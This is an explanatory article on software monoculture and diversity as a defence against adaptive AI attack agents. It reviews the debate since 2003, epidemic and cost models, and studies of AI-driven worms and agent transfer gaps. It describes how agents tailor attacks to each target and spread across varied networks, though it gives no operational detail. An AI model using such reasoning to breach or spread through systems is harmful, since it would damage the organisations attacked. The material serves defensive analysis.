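# Software Diversity and Monoculture as Limits on the Reach of Autonomous AI Agents

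## Monoculture, software diversity and the reach of an agent

In computing, a monoculture is a population of computers that run the same software or share the same configuration, and so share its flaws. Suppose a hundred small accounting offices all use the same version of one file-server program with the vendor's default settings. An attacker who finds a flaw in that program and works out how to exploit it can break into all hundred, with almost no extra work for each additional office. If every office instead ran a different file server with its own settings, the same method would work in only one, and the attacker would need a new flaw and a new method for each of the others.

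For human attackers, that extra work has usually been more effort than it was worth. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and react to what they find, can do a growing part of it unattended. It is therefore no longer obvious that the varied offices are much safer than the identical ones, or that an organisation should take on the extra training and maintenance that varied systems require.

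Engineers have built deliberately different versions of the same program since the 1970s, at first so that a single bug would not bring down a whole system. The security argument for diversity became widely known in 2003, when Dan Geer and other specialists published a report criticizing the dominance of Microsoft's software.

### Shared weakness

A monoculture is dangerous because its members share a weakness, even if each machine is quite well defended on its own. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measure this danger. They study AI models, but their measure can be applied to any population. It is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the members, divided by the size of the population. For a share of 90%, a hundred identical offices score 1/100, or 0.01,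 because one attack compromises them all. A hundred offices with no flaw in common score 0.9, because the attacker needs ninety separate attacks.

The protection diversity offers depends on how differently the systems fail, and systems that look different can fail in similar ways. In one test, researchers took twenty image classifiers of varied design and trained them further on labels from a single "teacher" model. Compromising 85% of them then took substantially fewer distinct attacks, although attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before. Office software has a similar problem, since products from rival vendors can contain the same library of borrowed code.

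Software diversity means differences in the programs, versions or program layouts that do the same job on different machines. In *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*, Coffman and Gearhart (2019) argue that diversity forces an attacker to spend effort on each target, whereas in a monoculture the same effort would cover all of them. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, lists diversity among fourteen techniques for keeping systems working under attack. Its stated purpose is to minimise common-mode failures, also called correlated failures, in which several systems fail together because they share a cause. That cause can be an attack or an accident, such as a faulty update that stops a hundred offices that run the same software at once.

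### Where differences come from

Most of the software variety in real offices is unplanned. This natural diversity arises from separate vendors, histories and choices. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) gives the example of web browsers, where companies competing for the same users wrote separate programs that do nearly the same job.

In artificial diversity, a tool automatically adds differences to copies of one program. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into something a machine can run, can give each copy a different layout in memory. The user notices nothing, but an attack that relies on code being in a particular place will fail on most copies.

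Identical programs can also be set up differently. This configuration heterogeneity includes differences in addresses, permissions, network layout, log formats and local conventions. For example, two branches of a firm may run the same payroll program, but one lets any clerk open the salary folder and the other lets only the manager open it. Such differences accumulate without anyone intending them, and they do not always improve security. NIST counts "configuration drift" among the changes that can make a system's protections less effective over time.

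Defenders can go further with moving-target defence, which changes a system's addresses, layout or software over time so that an attacker's knowledge becomes outdated. If a server changes its network address every hour, for example, an address the attacker finds will be out of date within the hour. A survey by Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019), *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, compares the method to a shell game, in which the player loses track of a pea as the operator shuffles three cups. It lists instruction sets, memory layouts, port numbers, operating systems and whole programs among the things a defender can change. NIST's glossary entry for *moving target defense* includes the aims of confusing attackers, shortening the time in which an attack can work, and making probing more difficult.

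A rival vendor's program may not contain the flaw, but a reshuffled copy of the original program still does, and a server given a new address is otherwise unchanged. Artificial diversity and moving-target defence mostly hide information that an attacker needs, so their value against an agent depends on how quickly the agent can find that information again.

### The layers at which systems differ

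"Different" is too coarse a word for comparing two offices. They can match at one layer and part ways at the next.

| Layer | Example of a difference | What may stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Two processor families | Code built for one of them |
| Operating system | Windows in one office, Linux in another | Commands and attacks specific to one system |
| Application | Mail servers from two vendors | A method aimed at a flaw in one product |
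| Version | One office installed last month's patch | A method aimed at the repaired flaw |
| Configuration | Other addresses, permissions or network segments | Routes that worked elsewhere |
| Log format | One event as a single record or as several linked rows | Detection rules and AI defenders used to one format |
| Staff procedure | Payment changes confirmed by telephone or by email | A deception that relies on one routine |

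In 2014, Baudry and Monperrus counted 25,000 plug-ins for WordPress, a program for running websites. That was enough for billions of combinations, so two WordPress sites could have looked and behaved nothing alike. But they shared a core, and a flaw in it would have affected both, whatever their plug-ins. Baudry and Monperrus see a general tension in software reuse, which lets developers build many different products cheaply but also pulls those products towards monoculture.

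*Moving Target Techniques* (2016), an article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes running one application on several combinations of operating system and processor. This may defeat an attack on the platform, but a mistake in the application's own logic could be present on every platform.

Some attacks need no software flaw. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes trials of AI attackers and defenders in cyber ranges, which are isolated networks for testing attack and defence. Every successful move from one machine to another in those trials relied on login credentials. An office that runs four operating systems but uses one administrator password on all of them has a monoculture at the layer these attacks use. Whether diversity protects against a given attack depends on whether the systems differ at the layer that attack relies on.

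### Why adaptation changes the case

Traditional computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, carry a small stock of fixed exploits, which are attack methods written in advance for particular flaws in particular software. Lohn (2026) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that mass attacks on a given target typically all fail or all succeed, because every copy tries the same thing.

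An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists memory, a computer interface and a web browser as typical tools, and notes that agents work with much less human oversight or assistance. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, looks for the ability to break a broad objective into smaller ones, which in practice requires write access to a computer and a choice of tools. An agent told to change a price on a shop's website might find that the usual menu has moved, read the help page and try another route, and this ability to adapt is also useful to an attacker.

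An adaptive attacker is a person or agent who works out a separate approach for each target. Skilled human intruders have always worked this way, but only against a few targets at a time. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper on the economics of attacks, distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, from attacks that take effort for each victim. Scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people.

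*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes the same choice as one between breadth and depth. An attack on a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to develop than an attack on one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers who wanted money mostly left rare programs alone. The researchers argue that large language models, the technology inside current agents, remove much of the cost of tailoring attacks and so allow attacks that are both broad and deep. This weakens the case for using unusual software as a defence, because rare programs tend to be less well protected than popular ones and were safe partly because attackers did not think them worth the effort.

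*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which tested an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of mixed machines, describes the technical change as a move from encoded to generated logic. Encoded logic is a chain of steps prepared for an expected target, and it fails when the target is different. With generated logic, a language model examines the target, writes an attack for it and revises the attack after a failure. A mismatch that would stop a fixed exploit gives an agent information it can use, such as an error message or a version number.

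### Reach and transfer

An agent's reach is the share of a population of real systems on which it can achieve its goal within a given time and cost. If an agent can get into sixty of the hundred offices in a day, at ten dollars an office, its reach on that budget is 60%. The figure might be higher with a week and a hundred dollars an office, so a claim about reach means very little without a budget.

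Transfer is how far performance in one environment carries over to another, and the transfer gap is the fall in performance when only the environment changes. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks on a familiar network and 50% after the administrator renumbers the machines has a gap of 40 percentage points. Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, ran a nearly identical test in a simulated company network, changing only the addresses. Agents that had tied their decisions to particular addresses did well on the networks they had trained on and much worse on the new one. Companies routinely renumber, divide and reconfigure their networks.

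A large transfer gap suggests limited reach but does not prove it, because the gap is measured between two environments, while reach depends on the whole mix of existing systems and on how many tries the agent gets.

### A weak and a strong hypothesis

The claim that diversity limits agents comes in two forms, and people who argue about it do not always say which they mean.

- In the weak form, differences between systems slow agents down and cost them attempts.
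- In the strong form, differences put many systems out of an agent's reach.

The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false. For example, an agent might need five times as many attempts in the varied offices as in the identical ones, but still get into ninety-five of the varied offices.

Delay can still help the defender, because each attempt is another chance to notice the attacker. Lohn's model of attackers who learn from failure multiplies the chances of staying undetected on each attempt. With a 5% chance of detection each time, an attacker who needs one attempt stays hidden 95% of the time. The figure is about 36% for twenty attempts and below 1% for a hundred. If the defender removes the attacker after detection, the delay has limited the attacker's reach. This calculation assumes that somebody is watching and that the attacker doesn't get better at hiding between attempts.

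Coffman and Gearhart expected the benefit of diversity to wear off. They thought each target would take an attacker a lot of effort at first, then less as the attacker noticed what the variants had in common, until diversity added nothing. They did not measure this decline. Against human attackers, an organisation might have had years before diversity stopped helping. How fast an agent reaches that point is probably the main dispute over the strong form.

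### The same differences affect useful agents

Odd menus and unfamiliar logs can hinder any AI agent, not only attackers. An agent that files invoices correctly in one company's accounting system may fail in another's, and an AI defender can struggle in a network where it has not worked before.

Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, tested defenders by recording the same simulated ransomware intrusion in three log formats. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 detected all five malicious stages in two of the formats but only one in the third, which put the facts about a program and its network connection in separate rows. The researchers included this single run to show that their method works on a real model. The cause is clearer from their simpler rule-based defender, which still detected all five stages in the third format but traced only three of them to the right program. A version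 that could join the rows traced all five.

Diversity helps security only if it makes more work for attackers than for defenders. Defenders have one natural advantage if they use it, because an organisation can give its own agent the network plan and the log manual, while an intruder has to discover both. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the AI defenders had the same untuned instructions everywhere, and the researchers attributed the remaining weakness in one company network to too little tailoring to that network.

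### What kinds of evidence there are

Arguments about monoculture identify mechanisms and points of disagreement, but they cannot give the size of an effect. Mathematical models can if their assumptions hold, though the assumption that systems fail independently is especially suspect. Laboratory experiments on varied software measure how many variants one attack can break. Most of the older experiments tested variants against fixed exploits or human experts, so their results may not apply to agents. Records of worms and outages in deployed systems show the harm shared software has caused at full scale, but nobody can rerun an outbreak on a more varied set of systems.

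The clearest causal evidence about agents comes from transfer experiments that change one feature of the environment and hold the rest constant, though the networks they use are usually small and simulated. Trials on mixed networks in cyber ranges are more realistic and let researchers count the machines an agent reached, but the results depend heavily on what the builders included. Attack agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* succeeded 41–100% of the time on static networks and 0–55% of the time once the researchers added AI defenders. Benchmarks and workplace records of ordinary computer work show how agents handle unfamiliar systems when nobody is trying to stop them.

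Real intrusions are the most realistic evidence and also the most biased, because investigators study only the attacks that somebody detected. They seldom learn how many other systems an agent tried and gave up on, and they can't calculate reach without that number. People who keep systems diverse can provide evidence on a separate question, which is how much money and staff time the differences take and what mistakes they lead to.

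## The argument over uniform software since 2003

Software monoculture became a public controversy with the report *CyberInsecurity*, published on 24 September 2003, when most of the world's desktop computers ran Microsoft Windows. In it, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that this dominance was itself a security risk. They wrote the report for a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and Geer lost his job over the claim, according to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*.

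The argument begins with shared flaws, since almost every office used Windows and a mistake in it affected all those offices at once. Networks made this worse, because a computer that an attacker has taken over can attack others. Geer called the result cascade failure. He explained the mechanism in Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monoculture*, a pair of short essays in which Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied to him. Geer wrote that an attack spreads most easily when all the machines are identical, because then "no decision-making is required" and the attack only has to find the next machine.

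Buyers could not easily leave Windows, either, because Microsoft had tied its applications closely to it. An office that switched operating systems also had to give up programs and file formats that its staff and customers relied on. Geer and his co-authors thought that this vendor lock-in kept the monoculture in place, and that the tight integration behind it made the software more complex and so more prone to flaws. They therefore asked for government action as well as better software. They wanted the government to make Microsoft either publish the interfaces that rival programs needed or offer products such as Office on other operating systems. They also wanted no operating system to run on more than half of the machines in a critical industry or in government, though one flaw could still expose half of them.

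The report was about Microsoft because Microsoft was dominant. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote it, said in a Computerworld interview that the risks would be no different if the country had standardised on Macintosh (*Improved Security Requires IT Diversity*, 2003).

Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money and that companies own computers to get work done. He pointed out that an airline standardises its aircraft to save on purchasing, operation and maintenance, rather than flying as many types as it can in case a design defect grounds one of them. The comparison is a good one for a single company, which can standardise while the economy around it stays varied. But if every airline in the country bought the same aircraft, one defect could stop all air travel, which is closer to what Geer feared.

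Scott Bradner (2004), a networking specialist, accepted the argument against uniform software but doubted that anyone could act on it. If an organisation spread its machines over ten operating systems with no common code, any one flaw would put only about 10% of them at risk. But he could not see how anyone would find more than three systems to choose from, and called the talk of monoculture "accurate but irrelevant".

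### The biological argument

The comparison with living things is older than the report. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) quotes an early 2002 letter to the journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, in which biologists wrote that infection in computers, as in animals, depends on how susceptible the population is. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) had already based engineering proposals on the same comparison. Its examples are ecosystems that lose species and become prone to fire and disease, inbred animals, and the immune system, which varies between individuals and so helps to stop a disease from spreading.

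They observed that manufacturers do the opposite and try to make every copy identical. Identical copies are cheap, predictable and easy to repair, but an attack script written on one machine will probably work on thousands of others. If attackers had to craft every intrusion for a particular machine, the cost of breaking in "would go up dramatically". Attackers would then bother only with sites that held valuable information, and the owners of those sites could afford stronger protection.

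Forrest and her co-authors proposed a way to vary software without relying on rival vendors. A programming language defines what a program must do but leaves many details open, such as where in memory each piece of data goes. Compilers usually settle these details the same way every time. The researchers wanted them chosen at random for each copy, a rule they summed up as "avoid unnecessary consistency". Many attacks depend on these details, which a well-behaved program never relies on.

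To demonstrate this, they changed a compiler so that it added a random amount of unused space, one of eight sizes, to some of the memory areas where a program keeps temporary data. This disrupted a known attack on a Linux printing program, which depended on exact distances in memory. They compared the random details to automatically generated secrets that hostile code needs in order to work. As with any secret, an attacker may guess or discover them, which limits the method. The method also cannot help with a flaw "within the box", meaning in what the program does when it runs exactly as written. If a payroll program lets any clerk open the salary folder, every randomised copy will do the same.

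In 2004 Geer took the biological analogy much further in a public debate with Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist. In *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, Geer (2004) argued that the lessons of nature should be assumed to hold for computers until someone showed otherwise. By Geer's account, the main counter-argument came from Charney, who said that a virus writer thinks and a mutating germ does not. Geer replied that evolution needs only some process of selection, and that a thinking opponent merely speeds it up.

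That reply saves the analogy but somewhat weakens the case for diversity. In nature the host species also evolves, whereas offices replace their software every few years, after a purchasing decision. If attackers speed up and offices do not, the same amount of variety will protect the offices for less time.

### Ranum's objection

Marcus Ranum, a security engineer, thought there was no monoculture to worry about. As quoted in Geer's debate text, he argued that two Windows machines differ in default settings, patches, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus files, and that nothing like a true monoculture could exist unless every system matched in all of these. In a mailing-list post, Ranum (2005) called the concept "ridiculous" and added that the cost of administering systems "go[es] off the chart" as they become more varied.

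Together, these points make a serious case. Ordinary neglect and local choice already produce a good deal of variety without extra effort. Deliberately adding more takes up attention that administrators need to keep machines patched and properly set up. Ranum could also point to experience. Securosis, a security research firm, summarised his later position in *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010): attackers had been breaking into systems every week for fifteen years, and the internet still worked.

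Geer answered that Ranum had confused monoculture with cloning. He argued that machines can fail together without being identical if they share enough vulnerability to pass a critical threshold, "a threshold you may recognize only after you have crossed it". He is right about the concept, but the claim is hard to test, because if the threshold cannot be seen in advance, a decade without a mass failure is no evidence against it.

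Ranum's list also mixes two kinds of protection. Last month's patch removes the flaw from a machine, while an unusual firewall rule may leave the flaw in place and block only one way of reaching it. Both work equally well against a worm with one fixed method, but an attacker who can look for another way in will get past the firewall rule much more often.

### Schneier's second thoughts

Schneier returned to the question in 2010, in an exchange with Ranum. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he still accepted that monocultures are dangerous. He described the Irish famine of 1845–9, when a single variety of potato succumbed to one rot, and contrasted it with South America, where farmers grew many varieties. He then listed three problems with applying the analogy to computers.

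Ranum pointed out that computers running the same software still differ locally. According to Schneier, the Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. Some of the others had current antivirus software or were on locked-down networks. Uniform crops do not always fail completely either. *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* (Rosenzweig, 2021) describes a blight in 1970 that destroyed more than 15% of the corn in North America, when more than 70% of American farmers grew the same high-yield variety. The number of systems that share a weakness limits the possible damage, but the actual damage can be far smaller.

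Schneier also complained that the 2003 argument had played down the drawbacks of diversity. A company that runs half its machines on Windows and half on Linux needs people who know both. He judged one operating system locked down by experts to be "far more secure" than two run by less expert staff. The claim depends on expertise being scarce. With enough good administrators for both systems, the company could have both diversity and well-secured machines, though it would have to pay the administrators' salaries.

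His last objection was that a company can't run enough different systems to gain much from diversity. The potato's diversity comes from hundreds of varieties, while a company might manage two operating systems or three brands of router, and he thought two "little better than one". Worse, an attacker can pick the weakest system, so adding a second one may make the network easier to enter.

A small calculation shows where he and Geer disagree. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of having a working attack on any given operating system, and the chances for two systems are independent. A company that uses one system everywhere has a 10% chance of losing all its machines. If it splits them evenly between two systems, that chance falls to 1%, but its chance of losing at least half of them rises to 19%. Geer was worried about the whole country failing at once, so he would choose the split. A law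 firm with confidential files on both halves would be better off with one system. Much of the dispute since 2003 comes from people having different losses in mind.

Schneier also noted that some uniformity is unavoidable because computers need common protocols to communicate. Geer had tried to keep protocols out of the argument on the grounds that a protocol is only a set of rules, and the code that carries them out is usually what fails. But his own example shows how hard it can be to separate the two. He mentioned attacks on machines that used a common network-management protocol, and blamed them on nearly everyone's reliance on a single tool to process its very complicated specification.

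### Configuration, technology and trust

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University (Schneider is not the Schneier of the exchange with Ranum), distinguished between kinds of attack, while others in the debate mostly spoke as if diversity affected all attacks alike. Their work was prompted by a US Air Force plan to buy desktop computers with practically the same operating system and applications throughout. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. They explained their reasoning at greater length in their report on a workshop held for the Air Force in October 2007, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008).

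They sorted attacks by the weakness that the attacker uses, and by who put it there:

- A configuration attack uses a mistake by the administrator or user who set the system up.
- A technology attack uses an error in the software, which the builder made.
- A trust attack uses a wrong assumption about who or what deserves trust, which the designer of the system or network made.

They recommended more uniformity to counter configuration attacks. Birman's lecture slides, *Dangers of Consolidation* (2014), give the example of someone who installs a mail program with its back door switched on. Suppose a hundred offices each set up their own mail server, and each has a 10% chance of making this mistake. On average ten offices will be open to attack, and at least one almost certainly will be. If experts prepare one configuration for everybody, and have a 1% chance of making the same mistake, the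 average falls to one office, but there is now a 1% chance that all hundred are open and a 99% chance that none are. The benefit comes from the experts' care, and uniformity only makes it practical to apply that care everywhere. If the experts were as careless as the offices, the average would still be ten, but there would be a 10% chance that all hundred were open at once.

The 2003 argument applies best to technology attacks, such as one that exploits a coding error in the file server that all hundred offices run. Birman and Schneider wanted artificial diversity, as Forrest had proposed, rather than a hundred different file servers. They urged the Air Force to move to Windows Vista because it randomised the memory layout of the operating system. They acknowledged that this protection works only with some probability, and that a blocked attack usually crashes the program. For an accounting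 office a crash is much better than a theft, but an air force in combat may need the program to keep running. They also warned that the data left behind by a crash could reveal the secret layout to the attacker.

Birman and Schneider argued that diversity can help the attacker in trust attacks. Computers inside one organisation often trust each other more than they trust outsiders. If those computers are all different, they have different flaws, and an intruder who gets into any one of them can use it to reach the rest. Birman's slides also give the example of a hospital worker who looks up a celebrity's medical records with a valid login. Diversity neither helps nor hurts in that case, because the worker would see the same records on any software. Diversity therefore makes trust attacks worse only when a break-in at one machine opens the way to others. Birman and Schneider's remedy for that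 was to reduce how much the machines trust each other, which would also remove most of the disadvantage of diversity.

Passwords don't fit neatly into Birman and Schneider's scheme, because an administrator who uses one password on every machine has made a configuration mistake, while an intruder who uses that password is abusing trust. More uniformity would not help, since the problem is that the machines share a secret. Birman and Schneider's advice to configure machines uniformly makes sense for rules, such as who may open which folder, but secrets should differ from machine to machine.

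Their advice was useful to the Air Force only to a degree that depended on how common each class of attack was, and the workshop had no data on that. The participants believed configuration attacks dominated because they were the easiest. Birman and Schneider expected attackers to move to the other two classes once configuration attacks were blocked, so counts of current attacks would be a poor guide to later ones.

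### The argument and AI attackers

Most recent restatements of the argument leave AI out. Zuckerman (2024), in *When monoculture leads to monofailure*, returned to the potato famine after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, caused a worldwide outage. Rosenzweig's essay, published by Lawfare on 1 October 2021, predates current AI agents and does not mention AI. He thinks most companies can live with monoculture risk but national-security agencies should buy office and communications software from more than one provider. Microsoft then had about 85% of the US government market for office software. Rosenzweig disclosed that his consulting firm had clients with interests in such questions.

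Writers on AI attackers seldom discuss monoculture. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) do not discuss it in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, although Schneier had been writing about it for more than twenty years. They expected AI to make rare expertise available to any criminal, and thought that attackers might search for new flaws during an operation instead of months before it. Carlini and colleagues came closest to connecting the two subjects when they argued that language models make it cheap to tailor attacks to rare software.

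An adaptive attacker of this kind undermines Forrest and Geer's shared premise that variety makes attacks harder. Forrest expected that if attackers had to craft each attack separately, only valuable sites would be worth attacking. If an agent can craft them for a few dollars, ordinary sites, which lack the stronger protection, become worth attacking too. Geer said in 2004 that in a more diverse environment attackers would need far more skill to keep the access they had, but an agent can supply a good part of that skill. His remark about decision-making also loses force, because identical machines still demand the fewest decisions, but this is a smaller advantage once decisions take little effort.

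Agents also weaken Ranum's side of the argument. The accidental variety he relied on is mostly differences in configuration, which an agent can examine and work around. Schneier had also credited how quickly defenders produce patches and antivirus signatures. A signature recognises features that attacks share, so it should be less useful if an agent writes a new attack for each target. According to the 2025 essay, defenders can no longer assume they will have time to install patches after a flaw becomes known.

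Adaptation does not create flaws, however, so an agent that meets a system without the expected flaw has to find another. Securosis argued in 2010 that attackers usually could, because the same classes of error turn up in everyone's software. It expected varied systems to slow attackers down but not keep them out. Securosis therefore accepted the weak hypothesis but not the strong one. Its judgement was based on experience and concerned human attackers. Experiments are needed to measure how often an agent finds a second weakness before its budget runs out.

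An agent can also reuse a method that worked in one office on every identical one, so a monoculture is still the easiest target. Geer's point about undiscovered flaws still holds, because nobody can patch a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and in a monoculture every machine has it. Accidents like the CrowdStrike outage don't depend on an attacker's abilities. Birman and Schneider's warning about trust applies to an agent as much as to a person, and perhaps more, since an agent can try every machine in a varied network to find the weakest.

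Schneier's premise that a second system will be badly maintained because experts are scarce is the one most likely to change in the defender's favour. He, Adkins and Evron suggest that organisations may come to use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software, including products they bought from others. They call this speculation and point to unsolved problems of compatibility and liability when customers patch software without the vendor's approval. If it works, a company could maintain two systems well for little more than the cost of one, and the main practical objection to diversity would be weaker than it was in 2010.

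## Models of spread, correlated failure and attacker cost

Geer argued that machines can fail together once their shared weaknesses pass a threshold, but he could not say where the threshold was. Models of infectious disease include a formula for it, and security researchers have adapted these models to computer worms.

### The epidemic threshold

Suppose an infected machine tries to infect β others each day, and administrators clean up a share γ of the infected machines each day. A machine then stays infected for 1/γ days on average and makes β/γ attempts in that time. If a fixed exploit works on a share p of all machines, about (β/γ)p of those attempts succeed early in the outbreak, when hardly any machines have the infection yet. The outbreak grows only if each infected machine infects more than one other before somebody cleans it up:

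(β/γ)p > 1

Diversity works by lowering p. The table assumes β/γ = 5 and machines divided equally among variants that share no flaws. Its last column uses a result from *On the Malware Front* (Kooij and van der Molen, 2012) for machines that can be reinfected after a clean-up. The infected share of all machines settles at p − γ/β, or at zero if that is negative.

| Equal variants | p | New infections per infected machine | Infected in the long run |
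|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% |

Adding a second variant cuts the infected share by more than half, and with five variants a worm with one exploit no longer spreads. Going from five to ten makes no difference to that worm, but it raises the number of variants an attacker must have exploits for to start an epidemic from two to three.

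Flaws shared between variants reduce the same margin. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* looks for the best way to distribute software over a network and takes into account vulnerabilities that different products share. If two of the five variants above contain the same faulty library, one exploit works on 40% of the machines, and each infected machine infects two others.

Kooij and van der Molen also calculated how many infection attempts an infected machine had to make before clean-up for malware to persist on real products, given their market shares in late 2010. The threshold was about 1.1 attempts on Windows, which had 88% of the market, and 93 on Linux, which had about 1%. They warned that market-share figures varied too much for firm conclusions, but a gap that large helps to explain why worm writers ignored rare systems.

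For an agent, p is its reach, the share of machines it can break into by any method, rather than the market share of one product. If an agent can break into 60% of machines whatever software they run, p stays at 0.6 however many variants there are.

But the agent is slower, which lowers β. Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of its test network, because each target required hundreds of calls to a language model. If an agent with a reach of 60% averaged 1.5 attempts before somebody cleaned up its machine, each infection would lead to an average of 0.9 others, and the outbreak would die out. Fast clean-up could therefore stop an agent that software diversity alone would not stop. Guan and colleagues expect this advantage for defenders to shrink as hardware and models become more efficient.

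Neglected machines can undo good clean-up elsewhere. In one of Kooij and van der Molen's examples, nobody ever disinfects 20% of the machines. The other 80% are protected well enough that malware would die out among them on their own, but the neglected machines keep reinfecting them, so about 13% of them are infected at any time. Schneier worried that a company's second operating system would be badly maintained. A worm with a single exploit usually couldn't cross from that system to the main one, but an agent might be able to.

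### Where to put the variants

In the calculation so far, every machine contacts every other equally often. On most real networks, machines communicate far more with some neighbours than with others, so it matters which machine gets which software. O'Donnell and Sethu (2004), in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, treated assigning software as a map-colouring problem. Just as a mapmaker gives adjacent countries different colours, they wanted to give adjacent machines different programs, so that an attacker on one machine could not use the same attack on its neighbours.

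Suppose ten offices exchange files in a ring, each with two neighbours, and each runs one of two file server programs. If every office picks its program at random, about five of the ten links join offices running the same one. If the offices alternate, no links do, and a worm with one exploit cannot leave the first office it enters. Alternating provides this protection without a third program, which is useful because, as O'Donnell's *Security through network-wide diversity assignment* acknowledges, few programs do the same job and are also truly different.

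O'Donnell and Sethu's algorithms let the machines work out the colouring without a central planner. They simulated the algorithms on a network of contacts taken from their university's email logs, and also tested how well each algorithm withstood an attacker interfering with the colouring. Algorithms that combined several assignment strategies did better than any single strategy.

A follow-up, *Software Diversity as a Defense against Viral Propagation* (O'Donnell and Sethu, 2005), measured the effect of software diversity on the epidemic threshold, using an artificial random network and a map of connections between internet networks. Even assigning software at random made it harder for malware to persist, and planned assignment made it harder still.

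Colouring helps most where each machine has few neighbours. On a flat network, which Guan and colleagues used and called a worst case, every machine can reach every other, including all those that run the same software. Dividing a network into segments therefore makes diversity more useful. But an agent that can attack both file servers could travel round the whole alternating ring, so colouring still depends on some crossings being difficult for the agent.

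### One breach or total loss

Epidemic models describe a whole population. An organisation that runs only a few systems has to decide which loss it fears most, as the earlier example with two operating systems showed. With three systems the contrast is sharper. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 chance of breaching each one, and the chances are independent:

- The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.
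- The chance that all three fall is 0.1³ = 0.001.

If the organisation used the same software on all three, and one attack either worked on all of them or on none, the chance of at least one breach and the chance of losing all three would both be 0.1. In this example, diversity nearly triples the first chance and divides the second by a hundred.

The first number matters for confidentiality, as in the earlier law firm example, and whenever one system gives access to the rest. The second matters for availability, for example when any one of three servers can keep a hospital's appointments running. If the three servers instead vote on every answer and the majority wins, the attacker must breach at least two, and the chance of that is 0.028.

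Voting of this kind is an example of intrusion tolerance, which aims to keep a service correct while an attacker controls part of it. Bessani, Obelheiro and colleagues note in *On the Effects of Diversity on Intrusion Tolerance* that its security gains depend directly on the parts failing independently. Even a small shared risk can greatly raise the chance of losing all three systems. If each system still has a 0.1 chance of being compromised, but 0.02 of that comes from a flaw all three share, the chance of total loss rises from 0.001 to about 0.021, roughly twentyfold. Experiments with separately written versions of one program have tested whether they fail independently.

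The average number of breached systems is 0.3 with or without diversity. Spreading investments in finance likewise leaves the expected loss unchanged, so it appeals only to people who dislike risk. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, however, presents an economic model of network failures in which diverse software lowers the expected loss, so diversifying can benefit even a firm that is indifferent to risk.

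This is because simultaneous failures take longer to repair. Suppose one technician needs a day to restore each of the three servers. If all three fail together, the first is down for one day, the second for two and the third for three, or six server-days in total. Three failures in different months cause only three server-days of downtime. With the probabilities above, expected downtime is 0.6 server-days for identical servers and 0.33 for independent ones.

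This calculation assumes the technician is equally skilled with all three systems. If unfamiliar software made every repair about 80% slower, the advantage would disappear. The economic model also includes spending on security technology and repair staff, so a firm can compare diversity with other uses of the same money. In the model, firms that consider the convenience of compatible software but ignore the cost of simultaneous failures buy too much of the same software.

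### What an attack costs

Whether an attacker targets a varied network depends on what the attack costs and earns. Carlini and colleagues model the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and developing an exploit for it. An attacker with a fixed exploit pays that development cost once per platform, and each further victim on the same platform costs almost nothing. An adaptive attacker pays for separate work on each target.

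Invented prices can illustrate how diversity affects the two kinds of attacker. Suppose there are 10,000 machines, an exploit for one platform costs $50,000 to develop, and an agent costs $20 per machine. On a monoculture, the attack costs $50,000 with a fixed exploit and $200,000 with an agent. If the machines run ten different platforms, the exploits cost $500,000. The agent costs $200,000 however many platforms there are, so it is cheaper when there are more than four. It would cost even less if it saved a working method and reused it on similar machines.

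This comparison leaves out failed attacks. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on crime for profit, points out that a for-profit attacker must cover the cost of all attacks, including those that fail. If an attempt costs $20 and succeeds 44% of the time, each break-in costs about $45. At a success rate of 10%, it costs $200. If the average break-in earns $100, only attacks with the higher success rate are worth attempting. Diversity can thus make a machine unprofitable to attack even though the agent could eventually get in. It gives no such protection against a spy or saboteur who does not need to make a profit.

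The attacker also has to find victims who are worth attacking. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable and one attack in twenty has to pay off, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everybody else. Attacking everyone avoids this problem only if attacks are very cheap.

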